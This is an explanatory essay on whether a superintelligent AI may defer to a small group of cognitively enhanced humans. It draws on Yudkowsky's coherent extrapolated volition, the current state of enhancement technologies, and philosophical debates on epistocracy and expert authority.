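# May an AI defer to an enhanced minority of people on behalf of humanity?

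## What deferring to enhanced people would involve

Under the proposal to defer to an enhanced minority, a very capable AI would take direction, on humanity's behalf, from a small number of people with improved minds. The improvement might come from biology, from running a copy of a brain on a computer, or from close work with AI. An AI able to reshape the world has to get its aims from somewhere. If it does what people say they want, it inherits their mistakes, and if it works out for itself what is good, it may arrive at values that no human shares. Enhanced people seem to offer a way to avoid both problems, because they would reason better than anyone alive today and still be recognisably human. But enhancement would reach only some people, at least at first, so the AI would be following a tiny group on matters that affect everybody.

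Enhancement here means raising a person's ability to reason, know or act morally above its previous level, by any means. The word is usually used more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) reserves it for biomedical interventions that improve people beyond what health requires, which would exclude AI assistance. It also observes that biomedical enhancements involve trade-offs and improve particular capacities, not whole persons. This applies to the broader sense too, since improving someone's memory and logic does not in itself make them fairer or kinder. The enhanced minority are the people who have undergone enhancement while most of humanity has not. Everyone else is unenhanced, whether they refused enhancement, were never offered it or cannot have it.

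An AI defers to certain people when it treats their judgement as settling what it should do, not just as evidence to weigh. For example, a captain who thinks over a storm forecast is weighing evidence, but would be deferring if they turned back because the harbourmaster said so and would have done the same whatever the sky looked like.

### Predicting improved people and asking them

The best-known plan for guiding an AI by improved human judgement has the AI predict that judgement, without enhancing anyone. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should start by doing what humanity would agree on if people knew more, thought better and had grown up farther together. His simplest case is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision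 but wouldn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would ask for if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to everyone at once and to much harder questions. The AI models people's minds, works out what they would want under better conditions, and acts where the answers agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives an example. Under those conditions, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second.

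Yudkowsky extended "thought faster" to include thinking smarter, with more computing power or more neurons. The people CEV consults are therefore hypothetical enhanced people. Consulting real ones would differ from CEV in more than the quality of the data, mainly because the two plans start with different people's values.

CEV starts from each person's own wishes and improves the reasoning applied to them, whereas asking a thousand enhanced people reveals what those thousand want. Suppose Fred has an enhanced neighbour who can see inside the boxes. Her word is excellent evidence that the diamond is in box B, but poor evidence that Fred ought to want a diamond. If she has never cared for jewellery and tells the AI to give him neither box, she is replacing his wish with her own rather than correcting his mistake. Most real questions involve judgements about both what is true and what to want,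 and enhanced people will not always be able to say which kind they are offering.

Enhanced people would also have a personal stake in their answers, which a predicted Fred does not, because they would go on living in the world they helped to arrange, among friends who may well be enhanced too. In addition, a model can add knowledge to Fred and hold the rest of him fixed, but no operation on a living person is guaranteed to do that. Whether enhanced people would keep the values they started with is an open question.

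Still, asking has the large advantage that anyone can question a living person, demand reasons and catch her in an error. A prediction about a Fred who never existed is much harder to challenge. Arbital illustrates the problem with ancient Greeks who build a CEV machine, look at its output and recoil because the future contains no glorious deaths in battle. If they overrule the machine, they lose the wisdom they built it to find, but if they refuse to look, they won't catch a fault that fills the future with paperclips.

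The two methods can also check each other. Before a volunteer is enhanced, the AI could record a forecast of what she will think afterwards, then compare it with what she does think. If its forecasts are wrong for people it can observe, nobody should trust its forecasts for the rest of humanity. If they are right, the case for deferring to the enhanced gets weaker, because the AI could then work out everyone's improved wishes from each person's own starting point. The test is imperfect because a real procedure may have side effects that CEV's ideal improvement lacks, and these could explain a wrong forecast.

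### Advising, vetoing and directing

Suppose a project enhances 1,000 adult volunteers out of a world population of 8 billion, and the method improves their reasoning. An AI with the power to make rules for the whole world then consults these volunteers on whether people may make lasting changes to their own minds. For example, someone might want to delete their capacity for jealousy or make their devotion to a cause permanent.

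Each of the thousand has already made a lasting change to their own mind, so they know what that is like and almost nobody else does. The change also gives them a stake in this question, and they gave a version of their answer when they volunteered.

They could play any of three parts:

- **Advising.** The AI hears the thousand's reasons, checks them, sets them beside what everyone else thinks and may decide against them. This is not deference.
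- **Vetoing.** The AI drafts a rule from other sources, and the thousand can stop it but cannot write a different one. The AI defers to their "no" and not to their "yes".
- **Directing.** The thousand settle on a rule and the AI puts it into force. This is deference in full.

Advising the AI can turn into directing it without anyone intending this. If the public can't understand the thousand's reasons, it can't answer them, and the AI hears only one side. In practice, the thousand are directing the AI, whatever their title, if no argument or evidence from the unenhanced could lead it to act against them. The AI itself may reason far better than any of the thousand. It would then need little help from them with facts and would instead want their human judgement about what is worth wanting, where treating their views as evidence is hard to separate from obeying them.

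Arbital describes one model of the veto, in which a single person looks at what the AI intends and returns a 1 for proceed or a 0 for stop. If the answer is 0, no other information reaches the programmers. The page suggests that this person, a volunteer, might sit in a room with explosives that go off on a 0. In another model, the AI predicts how the project's contributors would judge the plan on reflection, and that judgement can only approve or reject the plan, not correct its details. Both models are deliberately narrow, because someone who can only stop a plan has a hard time steering the AI.

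In Yudkowsky's sketch of CEV, future selves too alien for present people to understand should have a strong ability to warn that humanity will regret something, but should have to meet a much higher standard before they push humanity towards a particular goal. In the same essay, he had doubts about fixing that rule in advance. He was writing about predicted selves, but his reasoning applies at least as well to living enhanced people, and a designer who accepts it would let them veto decisions long before letting them direct humanity.

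How much power a veto carries, though, depends on what happens after it is used, and whoever decides that decides how powerful the veto is. If the law doesn't address lasting changes to the mind, and the thousand veto a ban drafted by the AI, people everywhere remain free to make changes that nobody can undo. If the law had begun with a ban and the AI had drafted a permission, the thousand could have used the same veto to keep the ban in place for good.

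### Where enhancement stands in late 2026

No method available today enhances people in the way the example assumes. The main biomedical methods either have not been shown to raise intelligence or are designed for patients. Brain emulation has progressed only as far as a fly's brain. AI assistance already works, but it raises a problem that the other methods don't.

**Embryo selection** is commercially available. Parents create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a company scores each one by adding up the effects of thousands of small genetic variants, and the parents choose among them. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) dates the first commercial service to 2019. It reports that Orchid Health currently charges $2,500 an embryo, on top of an IVF cycle that starts at around $15,000, and that Nucleus Genomics sells a package for about $40,000. Nucleus offers predictions about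 intelligence and screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. The size of the possible gain in intelligence is unclear. Nucleus claims it can find a 14-point IQ difference between one couple's embryos, according to *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026), but a sample report from its app, described in *Optimized Offspring*, shows a gain of 2 points.

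The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) concludes that the technique is unproven even for disease, that clinics should not offer it, and that nobody should use it to select for traits such as intelligence. According to the society, polygenic scores account for 5% to 10% of clinical variation, and the underlying data come mostly from adults of Western European descent. It uses type 1 diabetes to show how the figures can mislead, since a 35% cut in relative risk is a cut of 0.12 percentage points in absolute risk. Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that scientists are divided. Even if the scores were excellent, a person born from an embryo chosen this winter could not advise anybody until the 2040s, and would not have volunteered for the role.

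**Gene editing** changes an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among embryos. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported using base editing on early human embryos, with far less damage to chromosomes than in earlier experiments. Dieter Egli, the geneticist who led the work, says the technique isn't ready for reproductive use, D'Agostino writes. The near-term aim is to prevent disease. The start-up Origin Genomics wants to prove that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Intelligence is harder to edit for because it depends on a great many variants, each with a very small effect.

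**Brain interfaces** have reached late-stage trials as an aid for paralysed people. US regulators have cleared Neuralink to begin what the company calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implanted interface, the kind of study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's work so far. The implant reads the movements a paralysed person intends and turns them into computer commands, which restores some of the abilities lost to illness but does not improve anyone's reasoning.

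**Whole brain emulation** means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. An emulated person could in principle run faster than a living one, or in many copies. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fruit fly walking and grooming under the control of a replica of 139,255 real neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) stresses that the fly cannot form a memory, which is the limitation that matters most here. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announces a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as Eon's fly. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain has five years of data collection left and faces doubts about whether it can work.

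**AI assistance** is the only route open to healthy adults now. It needs no surgery or twenty-year wait, and it counts as enhancement under the wide definition if a person working with an AI can reason better or know more than before. However, the person loses some of the added ability without the software. Deference could also be circular, because if the thousand formed their views on changing minds in long conversations with an AI, an AI that defers to them may be taking direction from its own output or that of a closely related AI.

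### Why the proposals turn to a few people

Apart from AI assistance, these routes are slow and expensive, and those that involve surgery or edited genes are also risky. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine notes that insurance does not cover embryo scoring, so only people who can afford it get it. Many would decline it even if it were free. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reports on research in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. The other 39% did not say yes. Screening does not alter anyone's existing brain, so willingness to have one's own mind altered could easily be lower.

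Caution also favours starting with a few people, since it makes sense to try a risky procedure on a small group first. But a small group with sole access is dangerous. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt, who works on amplifying human intelligence and favours it, warns that people who already reject society's moral rules might capture a technology that only a few can use, or that the few who have it might begin to deviate morally. The proposed remedy is wide access, so that the majority also becomes more able and can keep the deviators in check. That seems right, but it doesn't help in the years before access is wide, when few people are enhanced and the AI already has questions to settle.

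The most prominent recent call for enhanced people comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. They think today's researchers are not smart enough for their belief that they have a solution to be good evidence that they do, much as alchemists could not tell knowing how to make gold from feeling that they knew. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect far less trouble with enhanced people's motives than with an AI's, because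 enhanced people would keep a human brain and human emotions.

The proposal requires first halting the race for superintelligence, then years or decades of work. The researchers should start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence only slowly and work inside a well-designed institution. Yudkowsky and Soares call the fear of a power grab entirely reasonable, and they are very uncertain that the plan would work. They write of a "crack team" in one place and "a large number of upgraded researchers" in another, so the size of the group is unclear, but it would be a tiny fraction of humanity either way.

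None of this requires the team to choose humanity's goals. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay separated the technical work of building an AI that holds to its purpose from the task of "choosing something nice to do with the AI", and the enhanced researchers would do only the technical work. The argument for trusting them with that work doesn't extend to choosing goals. An engineer's claim that an AI will hold to its purpose can turn out to be plainly false, but no comparable failure would show the thousand volunteers that they were wrong to let people make their loyalties permanent.

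The two jobs would be hard to separate in practice. Whoever builds the AI has to give it some starting procedure for finding out what people want. Yudkowsky conceded in 2004 that the choice of procedure has a large effect on everyone, though he insisted that programmers deserve no bigger vote than anybody else. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, he doubted that people of ordinary intelligence should try to implement CEV at all, even with a long time to think. If he is right, the enhanced would be the natural people to write the procedure that determines how everyone else's wishes count, which would give them a lot of influence even if they were hired only as engineers.

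### The decisions a designer faces

Whoever sets up the arrangement for the thousand volunteers has to settle the following questions roughly in this order, because each answer limits the later ones.

1. Does greater ability give the thousand a right to decide for the other 8 billion, or only a strong claim to a hearing? The answer limits which of the three roles they may have.
2. Whose wishes does the AI start from when it works out what people would want: everyone's, those of the project's contributors, or those of a chosen few?
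3. Who undergoes enhancement? A call for volunteers will bring in people who already like the idea of changing their minds for good.
4. What do the unenhanced agree to, and can they meaningfully agree in advance to follow reasoning that may be beyond them?
5. If the thousand come to favour lasting changes and most other people don't, how wide is the gap, and how much of it was there before anyone was enhanced?
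6. Is the part that enhancement caused an improvement in judgement, or a drift in values that the volunteers' earlier selves would have had good reason to reject?
7. What does the AI do if the thousand have explained themselves as well as they can and the two groups still disagree?

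## Does greater ability give a right to decide for others?

Suppose the thousand volunteers do judge better than anyone else whether people should be free to make lasting changes to their minds. It may seem to follow that the AI should do what they say. Philosophers since Plato have argued over the same inference about the wise or the educated. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), the philosopher David Estlund calls rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy", from the Greek word for knowledge.

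### The case for rule by the knowledgeable

The legal scholar John Danaher (2013), in *On the Need for Epistemic Enhancement*, reconstructs the case in roughly these steps:

1. Political questions have better and worse answers, whatever people happen to believe.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at finding those answers.
3. If there are such people, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when they hold all or most of the authority.
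4. So decisions are more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable few hold the authority.

Danaher finds the conclusion unwelcome but the premises hard to deny. Estlund accepts the first two premises. Rejecting the first would mean that no rule about changing minds is better than any other, so there would be no point in consulting the thousand or anybody else. Most of the dispute is about the third premise.

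Plato's *Republic* puts a small class of Guardians in charge because they can best tell what is good for the city. Aristotle objected that even the wisest person usually decides better with others. Estlund illustrates this with a college entrance test. The best student would score higher in a team with the next few best than alone, even though adding them lowers the average ability. By the same reasoning, the thousand might do worse alone than together with ten thousand unenhanced nurses, priests and parents. Aristotle made an exception for someone so far above the rest that consulting others would gain nothing, and enhancement is an attempt to produce people like that. His objection also doesn't give anybody else a vote, since, as Estlund notes, the thousand could listen to everyone and then vote among themselves.

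John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) combined the two positions. Everyone would have at least one vote, and the educated would have several. Mill wanted to stop the largest class from passing laws without having to persuade anyone outside it, and he wanted political institutions to recognise that some opinions are worth more than others. He added that people must be able to understand why some get extra votes and see that the reason is just. Education meets this condition better than wisdom does because it is easier to verify. Enhancement would be easier still to verify, since a clinic would have a record of who underwent the procedure, but the record wouldn't show that the procedure had made them wiser.

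Jason Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) argues from the failings of bad decision-makers rather than the merits of good ones. Brennan imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and a third that convicts a defendant for being a Muslim. He argues that the defendant has no duty to obey any of these verdicts, even one that happens to be correct. His competence principle holds that it is unjust to deprive people of life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through decisions that are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or made by people who are. Elections have such effects too, so he would give the vote only to those who can show competence, perhaps by passing an exam in basic social science and facts about the candidates. His principle would clearly apply to a worldwide rule on changing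 minds, enforced by an AI.

### Estlund's objections

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants that some people know better than others what should be done, and that assigning the right issues to the right experts would improve decisions. But he denies that this gives the experts authority. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

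A defender of rule by the knowledgeable could reply that knowing best is what gives someone the right to rule. Estlund answers that authority depends on what the people who must obey could accept. Under his qualified acceptability requirement, nobody has authority over others without a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, so a belief that one's own race should rule cannot block a justification. But a mistaken view can still qualify. Estlund argues that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it would not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

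He leaves the boundary between qualified and disqualified views largely open, which is a weakness for anyone who has to apply the test, but some cases seem clear. A woman who rejects the thousand's authority because she wants to be queen has no qualified objection. If she objects instead because she cannot tell whether the procedure made the volunteers wiser or only more confident, she probably does have one, even if they are in fact wiser.

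Defenders of Mill can point out that no sensible person denies the value of education in politics. Estlund agrees that a well-educated population would tend to govern itself more wisely, but he denies that everyone must therefore accept extra votes for the educated part of a mixed population. His demographic objection is that educated people may disproportionately have some other trait that cancels the benefit. In his simplest example, the people who seek education are more racist than others and remain so afterwards.

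A designer could try to correct for this by choosing educated people who match the population in race, class and gender, and adding religion if somebody objects. Estlund thinks two kinds of doubt would remain. Some biases, such as hidden racism, may be impossible to test for in practice. A person may also suspect that there is a bias nobody has thought of, without having a particular one in mind. As an example, Estlund imagines that highly educated people are more sexually frustrated than others, loathe their own desires and rule as puritans. Since privileged groups have often ruled badly for reasons that nobody recognised at the time, he thinks such a suspicion can be reasonable, and that a reasonable suspicion is enough to defeat the justification for their rule. In an exchange in Cato Unbound (2006) with the economist Bryan Caplan, who had statistically controlled for the familiar biases,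 Estlund replied that it would be hasty to assume there were no others left to discover.

Enhancement strengthens this objection because the procedure could add a bias to those the volunteers already have. If a treatment that sharpened reasoning also weakened attachment to family or place, the thousand might no longer understand why anyone would want a permanent loyalty or fear losing one. People have had centuries to learn how educated classes go wrong, but they have no such experience with a new brain treatment.

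If Estlund is right, the unenhanced also can't demand a larger say on the ground that they understand ordinary human life better than the thousand do. He would likewise reject a claim that rural voters deserve more power because of their special insight, or that victims of injustice know best what justice requires, since harmful traits might accompany those advantages too.

### The epistocrats' answers

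Brennan accepts the acceptability requirement and concedes, for the sake of argument, that a voter exam would violate it, but he argues that universal suffrage is worse. Democracies already exclude children, and no ordinary voting age is acceptable to every reasonable person. Some seventeen-year-olds are more competent than many adults, and a reasonable person could suspect older voters of hidden biases, such as a willingness to leave their children with large public debts. Brennan calls the voting age a real injustice but not a horrible one, and he thinks a well-run exam would be about as bad. He also denies committing the expert/boss fallacy, because he never claims that experts should be bosses, only that incompetent people should not be.

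This defence doesn't apply well to the thousand. Unenhanced adults who met Brennan's standard before the thousand were enhanced still meet it afterwards, just as a competent surgeon remains competent when a better one joins the hospital. An epistocrat could be right that questions about permanent changes to the mind need a much higher standard, perhaps one that no unenhanced person can meet, but would have to show it.

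Brennan's comparison with the voting age also depends on people being able to qualify. Children grow up, and adults can study for an exam. Mill likewise said that nobody who met the conditions should be refused the extra votes. But most people cannot qualify through enhancement while there are only a thousand places. Even if it later became free for everyone, someone who objects to altering minds would have to alter her own to get a say on whether others should.

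Other critics attack Estlund's requirement directly. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan calls it close to a circular defence of democracy. He thinks "because I know best", if true, is a far better answer to who should be boss than "because there are more of us". In *The distribution of authority* (2010), Quong challenges Estlund's claim that epistocracy involves an element of authority that democracy lacks. He suspects Estlund of presuming, without argument, that equal shares of power need less justification than unequal ones, but then offers his own justification for that presumption, drawing on John Rawls.

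Estlund also has to explain why democracy passes his own test. He compares it to trial by jury, where a verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because the procedure tends to get things right. He argues that democracy only has to do better than a coin toss and be the most accurate of the generally acceptable procedures. Williams (2022), in *The Problem of Political Credibility*, replies that the public will probably never be confident that democratic decisions reveal what is just. He would base legitimacy on the observable fact that elections and public debate keep the peace. That standard weakens Estlund's case for democracy, but it also weakens the case for the thousand, whose superior judgement is even harder for the public to confirm.

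One can reject the third premise without accepting Estlund's requirement. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) rejects that requirement but still denies that expertise is enough to give someone authority. He argues that an expert's authority has to compensate for some failing in the person who obeys, such as unreliable judgement, and that it cannot do so if much the same failing affects the policy of obeying. A poor navigator can safely follow a good one if she can tell who is good. But the unenhanced would have to rely on their own supposedly inadequate judgement to decide whether the procedure succeeded, whether the thousand are sincere and when to stop following them.

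In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) argues that the choice of who decides can change which options are available, so a group that picks the second-best of several good options may do better than a group that picks the best of several poor ones. For instance, the wisest rule on altering people's minds might depend on people reporting their own treatments honestly. If billions of people resent the rule because a thousand strangers imposed it, they won't report anything, and that rule is no longer an option.

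Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of rule by the knowledgeable, through mechanisms that avoid the demographic objection, so nobody has to choose between democracy and epistocracy. Enhanced people could presumably stand for office like anyone else, and Estlund himself is unsure whether he would object to the extra power of legislators and judges.

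Danaher would instead narrow the gap by improving everybody's ability to acquire knowledge. He warns that when people cannot follow the reasoning behind public decisions, they may either resist those decisions or defer too readily to the people who make them. In a trial, enhancing the judge or jury could make verdicts more accurate, but it is the defendant who is owed an explanation he can understand. Applied to the thousand, this reasoning would mean enhancing the people who have to live under a rule before the people who write it. But like any plan for wide access, that enhancement would come too late for the AI's first decisions.

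### If the enhanced are morally better

Mill and Brennan were concerned mainly with knowledge and competence. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2014), in *Egalitarianism and moral bioenhancement*, considers treatments that make people more altruistic or more just. A science that could do this could presumably also identify the people it had changed. Sparrow thinks these people would have at least an initial claim to extra political power, though he doesn't think they would matter more than others. He offers this as a warning to egalitarians, not a proposal. The strength of the claim depends on what justifies democracy.

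**Elite** accounts of democracy hold that ordinary citizens lack the time and skill to govern, so competing elites do it and elections decide which of them holds power. Sparrow finds the case for rule by the morally enhanced strongest on these accounts. If a small political class rules anyway, a country might get better government by allowing only morally enhanced people to hold office, and the public could still vote them out.

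On **epistemic** accounts, democracy is valuable because it tends to reach correct answers. These accounts usually rely on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 1,000 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time. With 8 billion it would practically never be wrong, so there would be no need for an enhanced minority. Sparrow replies that real voters aren't independent, since they rely on a limited range of media, and that morally enhanced rulers would probably have a better chance of being right. But the enhanced minority may be even less independent than the public, because they would share an enhancement procedure and perhaps an AI assistant, and if either misled one of them, it might well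 mislead them all.

On **deliberative** accounts, a decision is legitimate if the reasons for it survive public debate. In a large society most people can't take part equally, so much of the deliberation consists of people imagining what others would say. Sparrow argues that morally enhanced people should be better at telling good moral arguments from bad ones and less swayed by self-interest, so giving their opinions extra weight would arguably improve the result.

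Sparrow thinks such good people would not refuse power just because others lacked an equal vote. If it were right for them to govern, they would accept reluctantly, as Plato expected his Guardians to. He takes more seriously the danger that people without equal rights will revolt, though he thinks better government might offset it. He is worried about a disenfranchised minority, but if the thousand directed the AI, almost all of humanity would have no say.

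The volunteers in the example have improved only their reasoning, so they cannot yet make the claim Sparrow describes. He thinks that claim would be strongest for people with both kinds of enhancement. He also doubts that stronger moral feelings reliably produce better conduct. Greater empathy might lead a judge to acquit someone who is plainly guilty, and a stronger sense of justice might lead a parent to neglect a child to help strangers.

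### When the enhancement is bogus

Sparrow also warns that if moral enhancement failed without anyone noticing, a society could end up obeying an elite that sincerely believed in its own superiority but was no better than anyone else. People who had invested money and hope in a treatment would be slow to admit that it didn't work, much as astronomers went on seeing canals on Mars for years because they expected to. Moral improvement is especially hard to disprove because people disagree about what it would look like.

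Rulers might also use the science as an excuse while knowing it was false. Authoritarians already claim to be the only people fit to govern, and a certificate of enhancement would help them make that claim. Brennan admits a similar danger in his own scheme, since parties and interest groups would fight to control the agency that ran the voter exam. He suggests starting small, perhaps with a single US state.

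The danger is greater with an AI, because if it defers to whoever counts as enhanced, the body that certifies people as enhanced controls the AI. A fraudulent clinic could then take over the arrangement without persuading any voters. Before giving the thousand any power, a designer should therefore require evidence of their improvement that people outside the project can check. Outsiders can check improvement in reasoning about problems with known answers, but not in judgements about which changes of mind to allow.

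### Shutting others out, and counting for more

The enhanced might gain power without anyone granting it to them. Sparrow reports an argument by the philosopher Allen Buchanan that people's capacities limit how they can cooperate. Enhanced people might manage joint projects that others could not follow, and would have a legitimate interest in leaving out anyone whose participation would hinder the work. If those projects came to produce much of a society's wealth, the people excluded from them would in effect be second-class citizens. Sparrow adds that morally enhanced people could trust each other and save much of the resources others use to detect and punish cheats, which would give them another reason to keep to themselves.

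This could easily happen among the thousand and the AI. They might settle into a fast, technical way of working that nobody else can join, and they would have made the important choices before the public saw a draft rule. Buchanan's point explains how this could happen, but doesn't justify it. People who want to play chess with their equals have a reason to form a club, but that doesn't give the club authority over people who don't play.

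More radically, enhancement could raise people's moral status, so that they would count for more than others in their own right. Buchanan doubts this because he sees personhood as a threshold, crossed by anyone who can reason about what to do and be held accountable. Reasoning better makes someone an enhanced person but not a higher kind of being. Jeff McMahan thinks a higher status is possible, because protection against being sacrificed comes in degrees. It may be permissible to sacrifice a few power-plant workers to save a town from a reactor disaster, but there could be beings whom it would be wrong to sacrifice even to prevent such a disaster.

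Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, sides with McMahan. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Agar thinks persons are unlikely to be the highest level, because practical reasoning could improve without limit. He compares the levels to classes in a language school, where students of somewhat different ability can share an intermediate class but a big enough improvement moves a student up. He argues that ordinary people can't describe the next level, because understanding it would require the ability that defines it. They should therefore defer on questions about that level to sincere beings with much greater cognitive powers, as a student accepts from better mathematicians that 0.999... equals 1.

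Three examples are weak evidence for a law of moral status, as Agar partly concedes when he lists the limits of his induction. The comparison with mathematics is even weaker, because a student can check a proof line by line and mathematicians gain nothing if 0.999... equals 1. Enhanced people would be deciding whether their own interests outweigh everyone else's, for reasons that, on Agar's account, nobody else could properly understand. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating such beings, because even if they behaved perfectly, they might be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people for their own benefit, much as people use monkeys in medical research.

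Moral status is different from authority. A newborn, for example, has strong claims to protection but no claim to govern. If the thousand came to count for more, the AI would have to give their interests greater weight, but it would have no new reason to obey them.

### Six tests for expert power

Societies already give considerable power to people and systems that most citizens can't match in ability, such as central bankers. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) sets six tests for such arrangements and illustrates each with an existing or historical case. He treats all six as necessary, though he grants that no real institution passes them all perfectly.

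| Test | What it asks | Case | What Rost finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Why does ability amount to authority, and not just useful expertise? | COMPAS, a secret algorithm that US courts use to predict reoffending | In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let it inform sentences but not determine them. The secrecy remained. |
| Accountability | Can others see its reasoning, demand answers and impose penalties? | Central banks | Largely works, because legislators and their economists can judge results and replace the leadership. |
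| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | A six-month limit and social pressure held them back. Modern emergency powers tend to expand and persist. |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power to interfere with them? | The European Commission | Courts, governments and parliament all check it, but critics still find too little political contest. |
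| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels can't? | The EU's "yellow card", by which national parliaments can force a review | Twelve parliaments used it in 2012 and the Commission withdrew its proposal, but cited other reasons. |
| Resilience | Does the wider system survive if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Reforms added layers of protection but left much of the old system in place. |

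When these arrangements work, it is because the overseers can judge the experts' performance for themselves. Legislators don't need to be economists to notice that inflation is too high. Rost argues that the checks also make up for one another's weaknesses. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee, and the government can replace its governor. But if the expert is far more capable than its overseers in every relevant way, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together, because they all depend on people being able to evaluate what the expert does.

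Rost's extreme case is a superintelligent AI, so his pessimistic results don't automatically apply to a group of enhanced people. He distinguishes reasoning that outsiders can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even with full access to it. A judge's 200-page opinion is difficult, but a diligent reader can follow it because reader and judge have the same kind of mind. Such a reader could probably also follow the reasoning of people one or two steps beyond Einstein, but might not be able to follow that of people enhanced much further. Even if the enhanced people's reasoning could be followed, the AI carrying out their decisions could reason in ways its overseers couldn't understand.

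Rost also describes how a limited mandate grows. Legislatures hand over more subjects because the expert does well, the expert is tempted to exceed its powers in a crisis, and the boundaries between subjects are vague. A mandate to decide on lasting changes to the mind would be vague from the start. It could expand to cover psychiatry, religious education and the raising of children, and each extension might look sensible on its own.

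### Which role each argument supports

It is easy to justify letting the thousand advise. If they judge better, the AI has reason to hear them, and Estlund can agree because an adviser claims no authority. Aristotle's point supports taking advice from the thousand and the unenhanced together. On the deliberative account, the thousand's arguments would also get extra weight. The Wisconsin court's use of COMPAS is a precedent for keeping expertise advisory, but it depends on judges who can still reach their own conclusions.

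Brennan's competence principle supports a narrow veto, because it rules out decisions for how people reached them, whatever their content. The thousand could stop a draft rule that rests on a demonstrable mistake, but not one they merely liked less than another. An appeal court does something similar when it overturns a verdict after finding that the jury ignored the evidence. On this reasoning, an unenhanced person who could demonstrate the same mistake should also be able to stop the draft. A broader veto, which could keep any existing law in place, would need the same justification as a power to direct.

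Only the elite and epistemic accounts, along with Mill's and Plato's arguments, point towards letting the thousand direct the AI, and each has conditions. The elite account requires that the public be able to remove the rulers, but removing them achieves little if the AI has already made a rule permanent. The epistemic account requires errors to be reasonably independent and the gain in moral judgement to have been verified. Mill would have given the educated extra votes, but never sole control. If everyone else had one vote, each of the thousand would need about 8 million votes to match the rest of humanity. Neither Buchanan's point about cooperation nor the dispute over moral status supports any of the three roles.

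Greater ability therefore gives the thousand a strong claim to be heard, and perhaps the power to stop a provable mistake, but not a right to decide. Under Landa and Pevnick's approach, they could have more power than this, because unenhanced people could choose and later remove them. Their authority would then come from having been chosen, and their ability would only be a reason to choose them.

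## Everyone, the contributors or a chosen few: whose wishes the AI starts from

Even if the thousand volunteers only advise, the AI has to start from some group's wishes when it works out what people would want under better conditions. That group is its extrapolation base. In CEV the base is everyone alive, but a project could use the people who helped to build the AI, or a chosen few such as the enhanced. If the thousand were the whole base, the other 8 billion would affect the outcome only as far as the thousand turned out to care about them.

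### Whether a rare group's vision might be better

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay ends with answers to readers' questions. In the eighth question, Samantha Atkins asks whether the most desirable volition might be a rare one. She suggests that a single person or a small group might have a much better vision than the collective, and that most people might even come to want that vision once they were wise and smart enough.

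Yudkowsky replies that CEV is supposed to predict what most people would decide once they were wise enough. If Atkins is right about what humanity would decide, the AI can reach that decision by starting from everyone. His main reply concerns the word "better". An AI can learn what "wiser" means only from people's judgements of wisdom, so it has to take those judgements from somebody. It can't start with the judgements people would make if they were wiser, because it would already need to know what "wiser" means. In his made-up example, nobody can settle what "flongy" means by asking how they would define it if they were flongier.

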